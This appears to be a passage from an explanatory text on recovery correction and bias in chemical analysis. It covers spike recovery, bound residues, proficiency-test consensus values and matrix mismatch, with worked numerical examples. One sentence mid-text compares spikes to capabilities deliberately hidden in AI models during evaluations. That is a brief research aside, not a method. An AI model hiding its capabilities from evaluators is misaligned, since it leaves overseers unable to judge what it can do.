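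The timing of the analyses also matters. The laboratory analysed sample A twice before and twice after spiking on each of eight days and compared only results from the same day. A fault that adds the same amount to all of one day's readings therefore cancels in the subtraction. The laboratory analysed sample B once before spiking on one day and five times after spiking on the following days, so shifts between days remained in the difference.

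Subtraction also hides constant errors. The procedure described earlier recovers 80% of the pesticide, while a contaminated solvent always adds 0.020 mg/kg. Apples with 0.100 mg/kg happen to read correctly, at 0.100. After a spike of another 0.100, they read 0.180. The contamination is in both readings and cancels when they are subtracted, so the difference is 0.080 and the recovery is 0.80. If the laboratory then corrects its original reading for the recovery, it reports 0.100/0.80 = 0.125 mg/kg, which is 25% too high.

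Analysing pesticide-free apples would reveal the offset, because the result would be 0.020 instead of zero. The laboratory could subtract this before correcting for recovery, and (0.100 − 0.020)/0.80 gives the right answer. Where no blank exists, a CRM can reveal such an offset, because its certified value covers the whole amount in the material, not just the amount added.

### What stands in for the native analyte

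Every spiking experiment uses the added substance as a substitute for the native analyte. Thompson and colleagues call such a substitute a surrogate and distinguish isotopically labelled analyte, ordinary spikes and internal standards. These surrogates differ in how closely they resemble the native analyte and in what the laboratory has to assume.

The best surrogate is the analyte itself with some of its atoms replaced by another isotope, such as deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Its chemistry is identical or nearly identical to that of the ordinary analyte, but a mass spectrometer can distinguish them by mass. In isotope dilution, the analyst adds the labelled version to the same portion that is being analysed for the client, so each result has its own measured recovery. If the analyst adds 0.100 mg/kg of labelled pesticide and finds 0.085 mg/kg, the recovery is 85%. If the same analysis finds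 0.068 mg/kg of the ordinary pesticide, the corrected result is 0.068/0.85 = 0.080 mg/kg.

This assumes that the added and native analyte reach what Thompson and colleagues call effective equilibrium, mixing so completely that the extraction recovers the same fraction of each. This is usually easy for trace metals in organic matter, because strong reagents destroy the material and turn all of the metal, native and added, into the same simple ions. The same treatment might destroy a pesticide, so the analyst has to use a gentler solvent and hope that it extracts the native molecules as readily as the labelled ones. Labelled compounds are also expensive, and for many substances nobody sells them.

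An ordinary spike is the unlabelled pure substance. It is very common and costs less than a labelled spike. The instrument cannot distinguish it from the native analyte, so the laboratory measures recovery in a separate spiked portion and applies it to the unspiked one. As with a labelled spike, this assumes that the spike reaches equilibrium with the native analyte.

An internal standard is a substance other than the analyte, chosen for its similar chemistry. Laboratories use one when they test for too many substances at once to run a recovery experiment for each, or when a substance is not available in pure form, as with some new veterinary drug residues. The laboratory must then assume that the standard reaches equilibrium in the sample and behaves chemically like the analyte. An internal standard may dissolve more or less readily than the analyte, so it can bias the recovery in either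 direction, according to Thompson and colleagues.

### When the matrix binds the native analyte

The assumption that fails most seriously is that the added substance reaches equilibrium with the sample, so that it behaves like the substance already there. An apple tree may take up a pesticide over weeks, and some of it may bond chemically to the plant tissue or end up inside structures that the solvent hardly penetrates. If an analyst adds the same pesticide to blended pulp shortly before extraction, it stays mostly on surfaces and in the juice, where the solvent reaches it easily. The extraction then recovers a larger fraction of the added pesticide than of the pesticide the tree took up.

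In a hypothetical example, apples contain 0.100 mg/kg of native pesticide. The procedure extracts 70% of this but 90% of any pesticide added in the laboratory.

1. The unspiked apples read 0.070 mg/kg.
2. The analyst adds 0.100 mg/kg, and the reading rises to 0.070 + 0.090 = 0.160 mg/kg.
3. The difference is 0.090 mg/kg, so the recovery appears to be 0.90 and the loss 10%, when the loss of native pesticide is really 30%.
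4. The laboratory corrects its result to 0.070/0.90 = 0.078 mg/kg.

The correction reduced the bias from −0.030 mg/kg to −0.022 mg/kg, removing only about a quarter of it. In general, the corrected result is the true value multiplied by the ratio of native recovery to spike recovery, which here is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. A spiked blank would have given the same recovery of 0.90 and the same wrong result.

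The laboratory could not detect this error from its own data. A recovery of 90% is well inside the 70% to 120% that European pesticide control accepts for spiked samples, and more replicates would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong number. If it knew the spike recovery to within 3 percentage points (k = 2), it would place the corrected result between 0.075 and 0.080 mg/kg, when the true value is 0.100 mg/kg. Equation 11 covers the scatter of the analyses and the uncertainty of the added amount, but it has no term for a difference in recovery between native and added analyte. Thompson and colleagues list poor representation of the native analyte by the spike among the sources of uncertainty in a recovery, but a laboratory that includes it has to estimate its size from something other than the spiking experiment. A similar problem could arise in AI evaluations that test whether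 evaluators can find a capability deliberately hidden in a model, since a planted capability may be easier to draw out than one the model acquired in ordinary training.

If the spike and the native analyte differ only in binding, the native analyte cannot come out more completely than the spike, so the real loss is at least as large as the spike's. A spike recovery of 60% is therefore good evidence that the procedure loses a lot, but a recovery of 98% is much weaker evidence that it loses little.

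Spikes also work well for testing the steps after extraction. Once the native pesticide has dissolved, it is in the same state as the added pesticide, so cleaning up the extract or evaporating the solvent affects both in the same way. For this reason, the European Commission's *Technical Guideline on the Evaluation of Extraction Efficiency of Residue Analytical Methods* (2017) leaves losses in these later steps to ordinary recovery experiments and deals with extraction separately.

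Thompson and colleagues conclude that a laboratory cannot validly compensate for bound analyte and should not try, because the recovery experiment doesn't represent it. A laboratory that knows or suspects that its procedure leaves some native analyte bound has to describe the procedure as determining only "available" analyte, and should include that description on its certificates.

Suppose the apple tissue holds 0.022 mg/kg of the pesticide so firmly that none is extracted, while the other 0.078 mg/kg behaves exactly like the spike. The procedure extracts 90% of the 0.078 mg/kg, giving a result of 0.070 mg/kg, and dividing by 0.90 gives 0.078 mg/kg. The corrected result is therefore right for the available pesticide but 0.022 mg/kg below the total. The relabelling is more than a disclaimer because it changes the measurand to one that the laboratory can determine. It is little help to a client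 who needs the total, or to a regulator whose limit applies to it.

In the same guidelines, Thompson and colleagues also say that where there are grounds to suspect incomplete extraction of the native analyte, the laboratory should estimate the resulting bias in the recovery and include its contribution in the uncertainty. The laboratory cannot derive this estimate from the spike, but the advice is compatible with their position above if the estimate comes from other evidence, such as a harsher extraction that releases more of the native analyte.

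### Measuring both recoveries in the same material

The 70% and 90% above are invented, but the real effect can be larger. *Extraction rates of spiked versus native PAHs from heterogeneous environmental-samples* (Burford, 1993) directly compared the two recoveries in petroleum waste sludge, city air dust and railway-bed soil, all of which already contained polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs). The compounds studied ranged from naphthalene, the lightest PAH, to the much heavier benzo[b]fluoranthene. The spikes were deuterated versions of the same compounds, so the study could track native and added PAHs separately in one sample.

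Burford extracted the samples repeatedly with supercritical carbon dioxide, which is compressed and heated until it behaves partly like a gas and partly like a liquid. The carbon dioxide was either pure or mixed with 10% methanol. In most cases, 30 minutes with pure carbon dioxide recovered more than 90% of the spikes but only about 25% to 80% of the native PAHs. Most of the spikes came out substantially faster than the native compounds, in some cases ten times as fast. The conventional method, ultrasound with the solvent methylene chloride, showed similar differences.

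A laboratory that corrected its results using a spike recovery of 90% would therefore report between about 28% and 89% of the native PAHs. The figure of 78% in the invented apple example is towards the upper end of that range, where the underestimate is smaller.

Thompson and colleagues rank deuterated compounds as the best kind of surrogate, so a difference in chemistry probably does not explain the gap. The material held the native molecules more firmly than the added ones. The gap was widest for the lightest PAHs, which are also the most volatile. In Burford's interpretation, naphthalene would have evaporated from these materials long ago if something had not bound it tightly. The naphthalene left in an old sample is therefore the hardest to remove, while a fresh spike includes plenty that comes off easily.

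The difference persisted when Burford tried injecting the spike into the sample and suspending the sample in the spiking solution, and let the spikes age for up to 14 hours. Soil by a railway can be in contact with PAHs for years, so the experiment doesn't rule out that much longer ageing would reduce the difference.

The results also show how spikes can mislead a laboratory developing a method. An analyst who lengthened the extraction until spike recovery levelled off would have stopped at 30 minutes, when much of the native PAH was still in the sample. Burford concludes that spike recovery studies are not valid for developing quantitative extraction methods for heterogeneous environmental samples.

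These were difficult materials, and the percentages do not apply to fruit. The European Commission's extraction guideline notes that some pesticides stay on the surface of the crop, where the solvent only has to dissolve them. A spike is probably a fair substitute for these residues. For pesticides that enter the plant, the guideline is as strict as Burford. It says that routine spiking experiments cannot demonstrate extraction efficiency, and that doing so requires samples with incurred residues, which the crop acquired through treatment or from its surroundings.

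### Using residues that are already in the crop

A sample with incurred residues contains the analyte as it occurs in real samples, but the laboratory doesn't know how much. One way to find out is to treat a crop with a radioactively labelled pesticide, as manufacturers do in the metabolism studies they submit for approval. Burning a portion of the harvested crop and measuring the radioactivity gives the total without extraction. The analyst then extracts another portion and compares the radioactivity in the solvent with that total.

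Only part of the total radioactivity is pesticide, because the plant breaks some of the pesticide down and can build the labelled atoms into its own molecules. The European Commission therefore sets two conditions. The solvent should extract at least 70% of the radioactivity, and the compounds the regulation covers should make up more than 50% of it. A method that meets both will usually extract more than half of those compounds, which is acceptable under the guideline. This requirement is modest enough that the procedure in the constructed example, with its native recovery of 70%, could pass.

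Most routine laboratories never have a radioactive crop to test, because such samples typically exist only for a pesticide's approval. They can instead take ordinary field-treated samples and compare their own solvent with the one from the metabolism study. The guideline calls this comparison cross-validation. If the routine solvent extracts 0.070 mg/kg and the other extracts 0.095 mg/kg, the ratio is 74%, and the routine method leaves some pesticide behind. A ratio of 100% doesn't show that extraction was complete, because both solvents may leave the same bound fraction in the plant and give results that are too low. How far the ratio can be trusted therefore depends on the evidence that the metabolism study's solvent extracted everything.

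A laboratory with no second solvent to compare can vary its own conditions instead. The Commission's quality control guidance suggests analysing samples with incurred residues under different extraction conditions. It also recommends grinding dry products such as cereals finely, preferably to particles under 1 mm, and adding water before extraction. *An LC–MS/MS Method for the Simultaneous Analysis of 380 Pesticides in Soybeans* used incurred residues to compare the extraction of four pesticides from soybeans at different particle sizes. A spike added after grinding would be a poor test of particle size, because it starts on the outside of the particles whatever their size. If finer grinding or a longer extraction raises the result for the incurred residue, the original procedure left at least the difference behind. If the result stays the same, the extraction may be complete, or some residue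 may remain that none of the tested conditions can extract.

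## What do comparisons between laboratories add?

A laboratory that has varied its own extraction conditions can also compare its results with those of other laboratories, which may use different solvents, instruments and calibration solutions. The comparison shows how far its results are from those of the others, but it shows how far they are from the true value only if the reference value in the comparison is correct.

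### How a proficiency test works

In *Guide to the Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty for Quantitative Test Results*, a report for the European laboratory federation Eurolab, Hässelbarth (2006) distinguishes comparisons between laboratories by whether they are meant to validate a method, test the laboratories' proficiency or certify a reference material.

In a proficiency test, the organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that the portions are alike and sends one to each participant. After the participants report their results, the organiser removes obvious blunders, sets the assigned value and compares each result with it. According to ISO 13528 (ISO, 2015), the standard on the statistics of these schemes, blunders such as reporting in the wrong unit or swapping two samples occur in most rounds.

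Many schemes express the comparison as a z score, which is the deviation from the assigned value divided by the standard deviation that the scheme uses for scoring. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, but a satisfactory score is weak evidence about bias. If the standard deviation is 9%, a laboratory that reads 15% high still gets a satisfactory z score of 1.7. To estimate its bias, the laboratory needs the deviation itself and the uncertainty of the assigned value.

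### How the organiser sets the assigned value

The organiser can calculate the assigned value from the preparation of the material, which ISO calls formulation. If the organiser adds 1 milligram of pesticide to 10 kg of pesticide-free apple pulp, the assigned value is 0.100 mg/kg, and its uncertainty comes mainly from the weighing and the purity of the pesticide. This value does not depend on any participant's result. But ISO warns that the added analyte, like a spike, often extracts more readily than the native analyte. The container can also cause errors. Glass, for example, absorbs mercury compounds and can lower their concentration in a solution after preparation.

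A certified reference material already has a value that the organiser can use. But sending a unit to every participant is expensive, and some participants may recognise the material and know what result to expect.

A single reference laboratory can also determine the value, either with a reference method or by comparing the test material with a closely matched CRM. In the second case, it analyses both materials with the same method and adds the average difference to the certified value:

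x_pt = x_CRM + d̄

u_char = √( u_CRM² + u_d² )

Here x_pt is the assigned value, d̄ is the mean difference between the test material and the CRM, and u_char is the standard uncertainty of the characterisation (determining the value).

Suppose the CRM is the apple powder certified at 0.100 mg/kg and the test apples really contain 0.085 mg/kg. A laboratory whose method recovers 80% measures 0.080 and 0.068 mg/kg, a difference of −0.012. Adding this difference to the certified value gives an assigned value of 0.088 mg/kg. The 20% loss causes an error of less than 4% in the assigned value because it affects only the small difference between the materials. The calculation works only if the method recovers the same fraction from both.

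The remaining option is to use a consensus value from either a group of expert laboratories or the participants. A participant consensus is cheap and needs no reference method. *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), a minor revision of the same ISO standard, allows this approach but advises that assigned values independent of the participants' results generally have advantages.

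Whichever way the organiser chooses, the full uncertainty of the assigned value can include three more components, for differences between portions and for changes in the material during transport and during the test:

u(x_pt) = √( u_char² + u_hom² + u_trans² + u_stab² )

Organisers normally try to make the transport and stability terms negligible. ISO adds that the assigned value can have a bias that this expression does not include.

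### The uncertainty of a consensus value

If n laboratories report results with a standard deviation s_R, called the reproducibility standard deviation, the standard uncertainty of their mean is

u(Cref) = s_R/√n

The University of Tartu recommends calculating this after removing outliers, but considers it only the best available estimate because the uncertainty of a consensus of participants is not fully reliable.

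Organisers often prefer the median or another robust average, which a few wild results cannot shift far. If seven laboratories report 0.076, 0.078, 0.079, 0.080, 0.081, 0.083 and 0.120 mg/kg, the last result pulls the mean up to 0.085, while the median is 0.080. The price is a somewhat larger uncertainty when the results are well behaved. For normally distributed results, the median of a large group varies about 1.25 times as much as the mean, so the formula in ISO 13528 becomes

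u(Cref) = 1.25 × s_R/√n

When the average is robust, s_R is also a robust estimate of the standard deviation. For an s_R of 8.8%, the two formulas give the following values.

| Participants | Uncertainty of the mean | Uncertainty of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 34 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

A round with ten participants therefore gives a poor reference value for a laboratory that wants to find a bias of 2% or 3%.

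### Combining several rounds

The Nordtest handbook contains a worked example for ammonium nitrogen in water, in which one laboratory has results from six proficiency-test samples (Magnusson, Näykki and colleagues, 2017, 4th ed.; Swedish version titled *Handbok för beräkning av mätosäkerhet vid miljölaboratorier*).

| Assigned value (µg/L) | Laboratory's result (µg/L) | Deviation | s_R of the participants | Participants |
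|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 83 | +2.5% | 10% | 31 |
| 73 | 75 | +2.7% | 7% | 36 |
| 264 | 269 | +1.9% | 8% | 32 |
| 210 | 213 | +1.4% | 10% | 35 |
| 110 | 112 | +1.8% | 7% | 36 |
| 140 | 144 | +2.9% | 11% | 34 |

The calculation has the same form as for several CRMs, with the root mean square of the deviations as RMSbias:

RMSbias = √( (2.5² + 2.7² + 1.9² + 1.4² + 1.8² + 2.9²)/6 ) = 2.3%

The average s_R is 8.8% and the average number of participants is 34, so the assigned values have a typical standard uncertainty of 8.8/√34 = 1.5%. The bias component is then

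u(bias) = √( 2.3² + 1.5² ) = 2.7%

If the organiser had used medians, u(Cref) would be 1.9% and u(bias) just under 3%.

Nordtest calls for at least six such results, collected within a reasonable period. AQS BW describes six as the minimum for a reasonably clear picture, because chance has a large effect on any single result. In the example, the laboratory's own results scatter by 1.67%. Together with the 1.5% for the assigned value, this gives a single deviation a standard uncertainty of about 2.3%, so the first deviation, +2.5%, is unremarkable. A laboratory whose results were really 2.2% too high would still get a result below the assigned value in about one round in six.

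The mean deviation over six rounds is +2.2%. If the errors are independent from round to round, its standard uncertainty is 2.3/√6, or about 0.9%, so the mean is 2.4 times its uncertainty. All six deviations also have the same sign, which would happen only about 3% of the time if high and low readings were equally likely.

RMSbias is hardly larger than the mean deviation because this laboratory's results are all high by similar amounts. The Nordtest formula treats the deviations as a source of uncertainty, but here the laboratory has fairly good grounds to look for a cause, such as a calibration solution weaker than its label. The six deviations agree more closely than expected from the uncertainty of the assigned values, and most laboratories should expect more scatter.

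Hässelbarth lists proficiency tests as a source for what Eurolab calls empirical approaches, which derive uncertainty from the performance of the whole procedure instead of from an equation with a term for each influence. These approaches comply with the GUM if the laboratory follows the GUM's principles. Proficiency tests suit them well because the participant's result reflects every step from sample preparation to the final calculation. The result does not cover sampling or transport to the laboratory, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that the handbook's calculations leave both out.

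### When every laboratory loses the same amount

The ammonium laboratory read 2.2% above the other participants, but its difference from the true value could be larger or smaller. If the typical participant lost 2.2% of the ammonium, for example, this laboratory's measurements would be correct.

For example, suppose that 25 laboratories receive apples containing 0.100 mg/kg of native pesticide, and all but one use a solvent that leaves 20% of it in the pulp. Their results cluster around 0.080 mg/kg with a standard deviation of 0.004 mg/kg. The organiser takes the median as the assigned value and calculates its standard uncertainty as 1.25 × 0.004/√25 = 0.001 mg/kg. The scheme then reports 0.080 ± 0.002 mg/kg (k = 2), although the true concentration is 20 standard uncertainties higher.

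| Laboratory | Result (mg/kg) | Bias against the consensus | Bias against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant | 0.080 | 0 | −20% |
| Participant with a slightly faulty calibration | 0.076 | −5% | −24% |
| The one participant that extracts everything | 0.100 | +25% | 0 |

If the organiser calculates z scores using the participants' standard deviation, the last laboratory gets a score of 5 and fails the test. Its staff would probably look for contamination or a calculation error, and might replace a good extraction with a worse one.

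The total bias of a participant is the sum of two parts:

result − truth = (result − consensus) + (consensus − truth)

For the participant with the faulty calibration, this is −0.024 = −0.004 − 0.020 mg/kg. When all the laboratories use the same method, the first part is approximately the laboratory bias, the amount by which one laboratory differs from the others. The second part is the method bias, which affects every laboratory that uses the method. A proficiency test with a consensus value measures only the laboratory bias.

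A larger test would make this worse. With 100 participants, the calculated uncertainty would fall to 0.0005 mg/kg, but the consensus would still be 0.080 mg/kg. More rounds would not help either, because averaging over six rounds reduces chance errors in the assigned values but not a loss that the participants share in every round. The Nordtest calculation would then give the typical laboratory a small u(bias), even though its results were a fifth too low.

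The University of Tartu gives a general warning that uncertain consensus values lead to an overestimate of u(bias). This holds for chance errors in the consensus, which inflate both RMSbias and u(Cref). A shared loss instead leads to an underestimate, because it reduces the laboratory's apparent deviation without adding to the scatter from which the organiser calculates the uncertainty.

### What can reveal a shared bias

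An assigned value from outside the group reveals the error directly. If a reference laboratory using a complete extraction had measured 0.100 mg/kg, nearly every participant would show a bias of about −20%. An assigned value from formulation, which is based on the amount of pesticide the organiser adds, might reveal only part of the loss. For example, if the solvent recovers 90% of the added pesticide, the bias would appear to be −10%.

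Eurofins, which runs proficiency tests for nitrogen in wastewater, combines a consensus with a check of this kind. Participants receive pairs of samples that differ by a known spike. The assigned value for ammonium is a consensus based on the median of all laboratories, but Eurofins calculates the spike from the preparation of the samples and uses a t-test to compare it with the difference that the laboratories found. If the spike is 0.50 mg/L and the medians are 0.80 and 1.20 mg/L, the laboratories as a group found only 0.40 of the 0.50 mg/L, which suggests a shared loss of 20%. Like any spike, this check cannot detect constant contamination or incomplete recovery of bound native analyte, although binding matters less for ammonium dissolved in water than for a pesticide in fruit.

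Consensus values for related quantities can also be inconsistent. Eurofins sets one for nitrate and another for nitrite and nitrate together. If the first were 3.0 mg/L of nitrogen and the second 2.9 mg/L, at least one would have to be wrong, because nitrate alone cannot exceed the total. We could not tell which from the two values alone, and a difference this small might be within their uncertainty.

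Without an outside value, the best clue to a bias is a difference between methods. Suppose that 13 of the 25 laboratories use the weak solvent and 12 use one that extracts everything. The results then form two groups, around 0.080 and 0.100 mg/kg. The mean is about 0.090, which hardly any laboratory found, and the median falls at the upper edge of the lower group. ISO recommends that someone with suitable expertise look at a plot of the results before any calculation, because two peaks may be a sign of different methods, contaminated samples or badly worded instructions. The organiser should resolve the problem before evaluating any laboratory.

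The two peaks show that at least one group is biased, but not which one. The chemistry of the methods can sometimes settle this. If the methods differ only in how much pesticide the solvent releases, the higher group is closer to the true value. But if the stronger solvent also extracts a compound that the instrument cannot distinguish from the pesticide, that group's results may be too high.

When only three laboratories are in the higher group, their results look like outliers. A robust average gives them little influence, so the consensus stays close to 0.080. Robust statistics therefore limit the influence of a few correct laboratories as well as a few careless ones. An organiser who records each participant's method can at least check whether the outlying laboratories used the same solvent.

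Agreement between laboratories is stronger evidence against bias when they use different methods, but only for the steps in which the methods differ. Laboratories that use different instruments but the same solvent will still share the extraction loss. The same applies when several evaluators test an AI model with similar harnesses.

For an operationally defined measurand, the prescribed method determines the target value, so results from other methods may not belong in the consensus. Eurofins treats total nitrogen this way and bases its assigned value on the median for five listed methods. A higher nitrogen result from an unlisted method therefore does not show that the consensus is too low.

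### Trials of a single method

In a collaborative trial, all the laboratories follow one written method, because the purpose is to learn how the method performs when different laboratories use it. The ISO 5725 series describes how to run such trials. Its fifth part (ISO, 2025) distinguishes precision from trueness, which is the agreement between the average of many results and the true or accepted reference value. A trial needs a reference value to measure trueness, but not to measure precision.

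Each laboratory analyses the same material several times. The scatter within a laboratory gives the repeatability standard deviation, s_r, and the differences between laboratories, after allowing for that scatter, give the between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L. Together they form the reproducibility standard deviation:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

If s_r is 3% and s_L is 4%, s_R is 5%. One laboratory's calibration may be slightly off and another's oven slightly too cool, and each fault affects all of that laboratory's results. s_L is the standard deviation of these laboratory biases. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, therefore already includes a typical laboratory's bias.

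It does not include the method's own bias. If the written method prescribes the weak solvent, all the participants lose 20% of the pesticide and s_R is still 5%. A laboratory that reported 0.080 mg/kg with twice this standard deviation would give an interval of 0.072 to 0.088 mg/kg, which excludes the true value of 0.100. To find the method bias, the organiser has to include a material with an independent reference value and compare it with the mean of all the laboratories. For p laboratories with n analyses each, the standard uncertainty of the method bias is

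u(δ) = √( (s_L² + s_r²/n)/p + u(Cref)² )

With 16 laboratories, two analyses each and a reference value known to 1%, this gives √((16 + 4.5)/16 + 1) = 1.5%. A method bias of 20% would be clear, but one of 2% could be due to chance.

ISO 21748, the standard for using trial data in uncertainty estimates, combines these components for a laboratory that adopts the method. After any correction for the method bias, the standard uncertainty of a result is

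u = √( s_R² + u(δ)² + Σ cᵢ²u(xᵢ)² )

The last term covers influences that the trial did not vary, such as taking a small portion from a coarse, uneven sample when the trial used fine powder. Each cᵢ converts the uncertainty of an influence into its effect on the result. With no such influences, the example gives √(25 + 2.3) = 5.2%.

The laboratory may use this figure only if it shows that it performs like the participants in the trial, with similar repeatability and a bias no larger than the trial results suggest. If it analyses a CRM nine times, and the certified value has negligible uncertainty, the deviation of its mean from that value should have a standard deviation of about √(4² + 3²/9) = 4.1%. A deviation of up to about 8%, after allowing for the method bias, would be consistent with the trial.

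Suppose the laboratory finds a bias of −6%. It passes, and it should not add the 6% to the calculation, because s_L already allows for biases of this size. Adding it would count the laboratory bias twice and raise the standard uncertainty from 5.2% to 8.0%. Combining Nordtest's u(bias) with s_R would also count the bias twice. Nordtest's u(bias) should be combined with the laboratory's own long-term scatter, which does not include its bias.

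The expanded uncertainty can differ greatly depending on whether it is based on trial data or the laboratory's own data. AQS BW suggests 2 × s_R as a rough estimate when a laboratory has no better data and the requirements are modest. For ammonium this is about 18%, while the laboratory's own scatter of 1.67% and u(bias) of 2.7% give only 6.4%. AQS BW notes that the rough figure can also be too small if the real samples are less uniform than those in the comparison or have a different matrix.

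A laboratory that has precisely measured its own bias as −6% therefore has little reason to rely on s_R, because the 5.2% describes a laboratory chosen at random from those that could have taken part. The laboratory with the measured bias can look for the cause or correct its results, and then calculate the uncertainty from its own precision and the uncertainty of the correction.

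## Does a bias found on reference samples hold for the real sample?

A laboratory that corrects its results for a bias has usually measured that bias on a reference material, a spiked sample or a proficiency-test sample, but its clients send other materials. The correction is right for a client's sample only if the procedure recovers the same fraction of the analyte from it as from the material used to measure the bias.

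### When the matrix differs

Thompson and colleagues use the term "matrix mismatch" for applying a recovery measured in one matrix to another. This is common with food reference materials, which producers have to dry and powder to keep them uniform and stable. A solvent is unlikely to extract the same fraction of the analyte from a dry powder as from fresh fruit. Cooking or industrial processing can also change the recovery. Even with two specimens of bovine liver, an analyst may have to assume without evidence that the recovery is the same.

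How closely the matrices must match depends on the procedure. In Eurachem's examples, a laboratory measuring the mass a sediment loses on drying does not need to know the type of sediment, but one measuring copper by atomic spectroscopy needs to know whether the sediment comes from a river or the sea, because a high salt content interferes with the measurement.

A corrected result equals the true value multiplied by the sample's recovery and divided by the reference material's recovery. Suppose a laboratory finds a recovery of 0.80 on its reference material and divides all its results by 0.80. The corrected result for apples containing 0.100 mg/kg of pesticide then depends on how much of the pesticide the procedure recovers from the apples.

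| Real recovery from the apples | Uncorrected result (mg/kg) | Corrected result (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.119 |

If the recovery from the real sample is 0.89, the corrected result is as far above the true value as the uncorrected one is below it. If the recovery is any higher, the correction makes the error larger.

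Spiking every client's sample would avoid the mismatch in principle, although the spike might still be easier to extract than bound native analyte. Thompson and colleagues consider this too expensive for much routine work, so laboratories usually spike one representative sample in each run.

### When the concentration differs

Recovery can also change with the amount of analyte, even in a single matrix. Thompson and colleagues explain this by adsorption, in which molecules stick to a surface. The matrix and the laboratory's glassware have a limited number of sites that hold the analyte irreversibly. At very low concentrations, nearly all of the analyte may stick, so recovery is close to zero. Once the sites are full, the procedure can recover any further analyte. At high concentrations, the amount lost is such a small part of the total that recovery is effectively complete.

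In the simplest case, the sites hold a fixed amount a, and the recovery at a concentration C greater than a is (C − a)/C. If a is 0.010 mg/kg and there are no other errors, the recoveries are as follows.

| True concentration (mg/kg) | Result (mg/kg) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 0.050 | 0.040 | 80% |
| 0.100 | 0.090 | 90% |
| 1.000 | 0.990 | 99% |

A laboratory that measures the recovery at 0.100 mg/kg and uses it to correct the result for a sample containing 0.020 mg/kg reports 0.010/0.90 = 0.011 mg/kg, a little over half the true value. If it does the reverse, it reports 0.090/0.50 = 0.180 mg/kg, which is 80% too high. The right correction here is to add 0.010 mg/kg to every result above zero, but a laboratory cannot know that from a single reference concentration.

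Spiking a sample that already contains the analyte would hide this loss, just as it hides constant contamination. In apples containing 0.100 mg/kg of the pesticide, the native pesticide has already filled the binding sites, so recovery of the spike is 100% even though the original reading is 10% too low.

Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend recovery experiments over the whole range of concentrations, which is easiest with a spiked blank. A laboratory without the resources for this should test at the concentration that matters most, such as a legal limit, and allow extra uncertainty elsewhere. Eurachem, however, considers it adequate in most cases to assume a constant recovery, because at low concentrations the scatter of the results usually outweighs any change in the recovery. That is reasonable for a single result near the detection limit, but averaging many such results would reduce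 the scatter but not the error in the recovery.

### Commutability

In laboratory medicine, a reference material that behaves like real samples is called commutable. Kallner (2018), in *Estimation of bias using reference material*, explains that this means the relation between signal and concentration is the same in the material as in patient samples.

The formal definition of commutability, which Kallner quotes from the international vocabulary, compares two measurement procedures. If a routine procedure reads 5% higher than a reference procedure on blood from patients, it should also read 5% higher on a commutable reference material. Suppose it instead reads 10% lower on a reference material, perhaps because a preservative suppresses the signal. The laboratory will then calculate a recovery of 0.90, although the recovery from blood is 1.05. A patient with a true concentration of 100 units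 will get a reading of 105, and dividing by 0.90 to correct it will raise the result to 117.

Commutability is defined for two given procedures, so a material can be commutable for one pair and not for another. For example, the preservative might not affect an instrument that detects the substance in a different way. A material with a correct certificate can therefore still be unsuitable for a particular laboratory.

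The usual bias calculation does not show whether a reference material behaves differently from patient samples. In Kallner's example, nine results on a reference material have a mean of 37.67, and the assigned value is 40 with a standard uncertainty of 2. The difference of −2.33 is well within the ±4.68 that chance could explain, so the procedure passes. That conclusion applies to the reference material. Extending it to patient samples requires measuring them and the material with both procedures and checking that both kinds of sample follow the same relation.

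Kallner advises special care when the measurand is poorly defined, as it often is for proteins and protein hormones. Laboratories commonly measure these with antibodies. A hormone can circulate in several forms, and an antibody may bind some forms better than others, so a reference material containing one purified form may not behave like a patient's blood.

### Splitting the recovery into three parts

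Barwick and Ellison (1999) proposed a way to keep these effects apart. They wrote the recovery for a particular sample as a product of three factors:

R = R̄m × Rs × Rrep

R̄m is the method's mean recovery, which the laboratory measures on reference materials or spiked samples. Eurachem's equations for a mean recovery give its uncertainty.

The factor Rs allows for the difference in recovery between this sample and the materials used to estimate the mean recovery. A laboratory usually has no reason to expect an unknown sample's recovery to be above or below average, so it sets Rs to 1. The uncertainty of Rs is the standard deviation of the recoveries from different matrices.

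Rrep accounts for the difference between a spike and native analyte. It is unnecessary if the reference material already contained the analyte in its natural form. If the laboratory used a spike, it needs separate evidence to estimate this difference, such as a comparison with a suitable CRM or a more thorough extraction of samples with incurred residues.

The relative uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In an invented example, a laboratory spikes ten kinds of fruit and finds a mean recovery of 0.90. The recoveries have a relative standard deviation of 5%, and the mean has a relative standard uncertainty of 1.6%. Experiments on field-treated fruit show that the procedure recovers native pesticide only 0.78 times as well as the spike, with a relative uncertainty of 5%. The recovery for an unknown fruit sample is then

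R = 0.90 × 1 × 0.78 = 0.70

u(R)/R = √(1.6² + 5² + 5²) = 7.2%

If the sample gives a reading of 0.070 mg/kg, the corrected result is 0.100 ± 0.014 mg/kg (k = 2), leaving aside the scatter of the reading. A laboratory that used only the mean recovery of the spikes would report 0.078 ± 0.002 mg/kg. This narrower interval would miss a true value of 0.100 mg/kg.

### The mean recovery and the next sample

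The 1.6% and the 5% in this example come from the same ten recoveries. The 5% is how much the recovery varies from one kind of fruit to another. Dividing it by √10 gives the 1.6%, which is the uncertainty in the average recovery for fruit in general.

Testing more reference materials reduces the uncertainty of the average recovery but not the variation in recovery between fruits. If the recoveries from N tested matrices have a standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty for the next unknown sample is √(s² + s²/N). For an s of 5%, this gives the following values:

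| Matrices tested | Uncertainty of the mean recovery | Uncertainty of the recovery for the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.0% |

A client who sends one sample needs the last column. The uncertainty of the mean is more useful to someone who averages results over many kinds of fruit, such as an agency estimating how much pesticide a population eats, because the differences between fruits partly cancel in the average.

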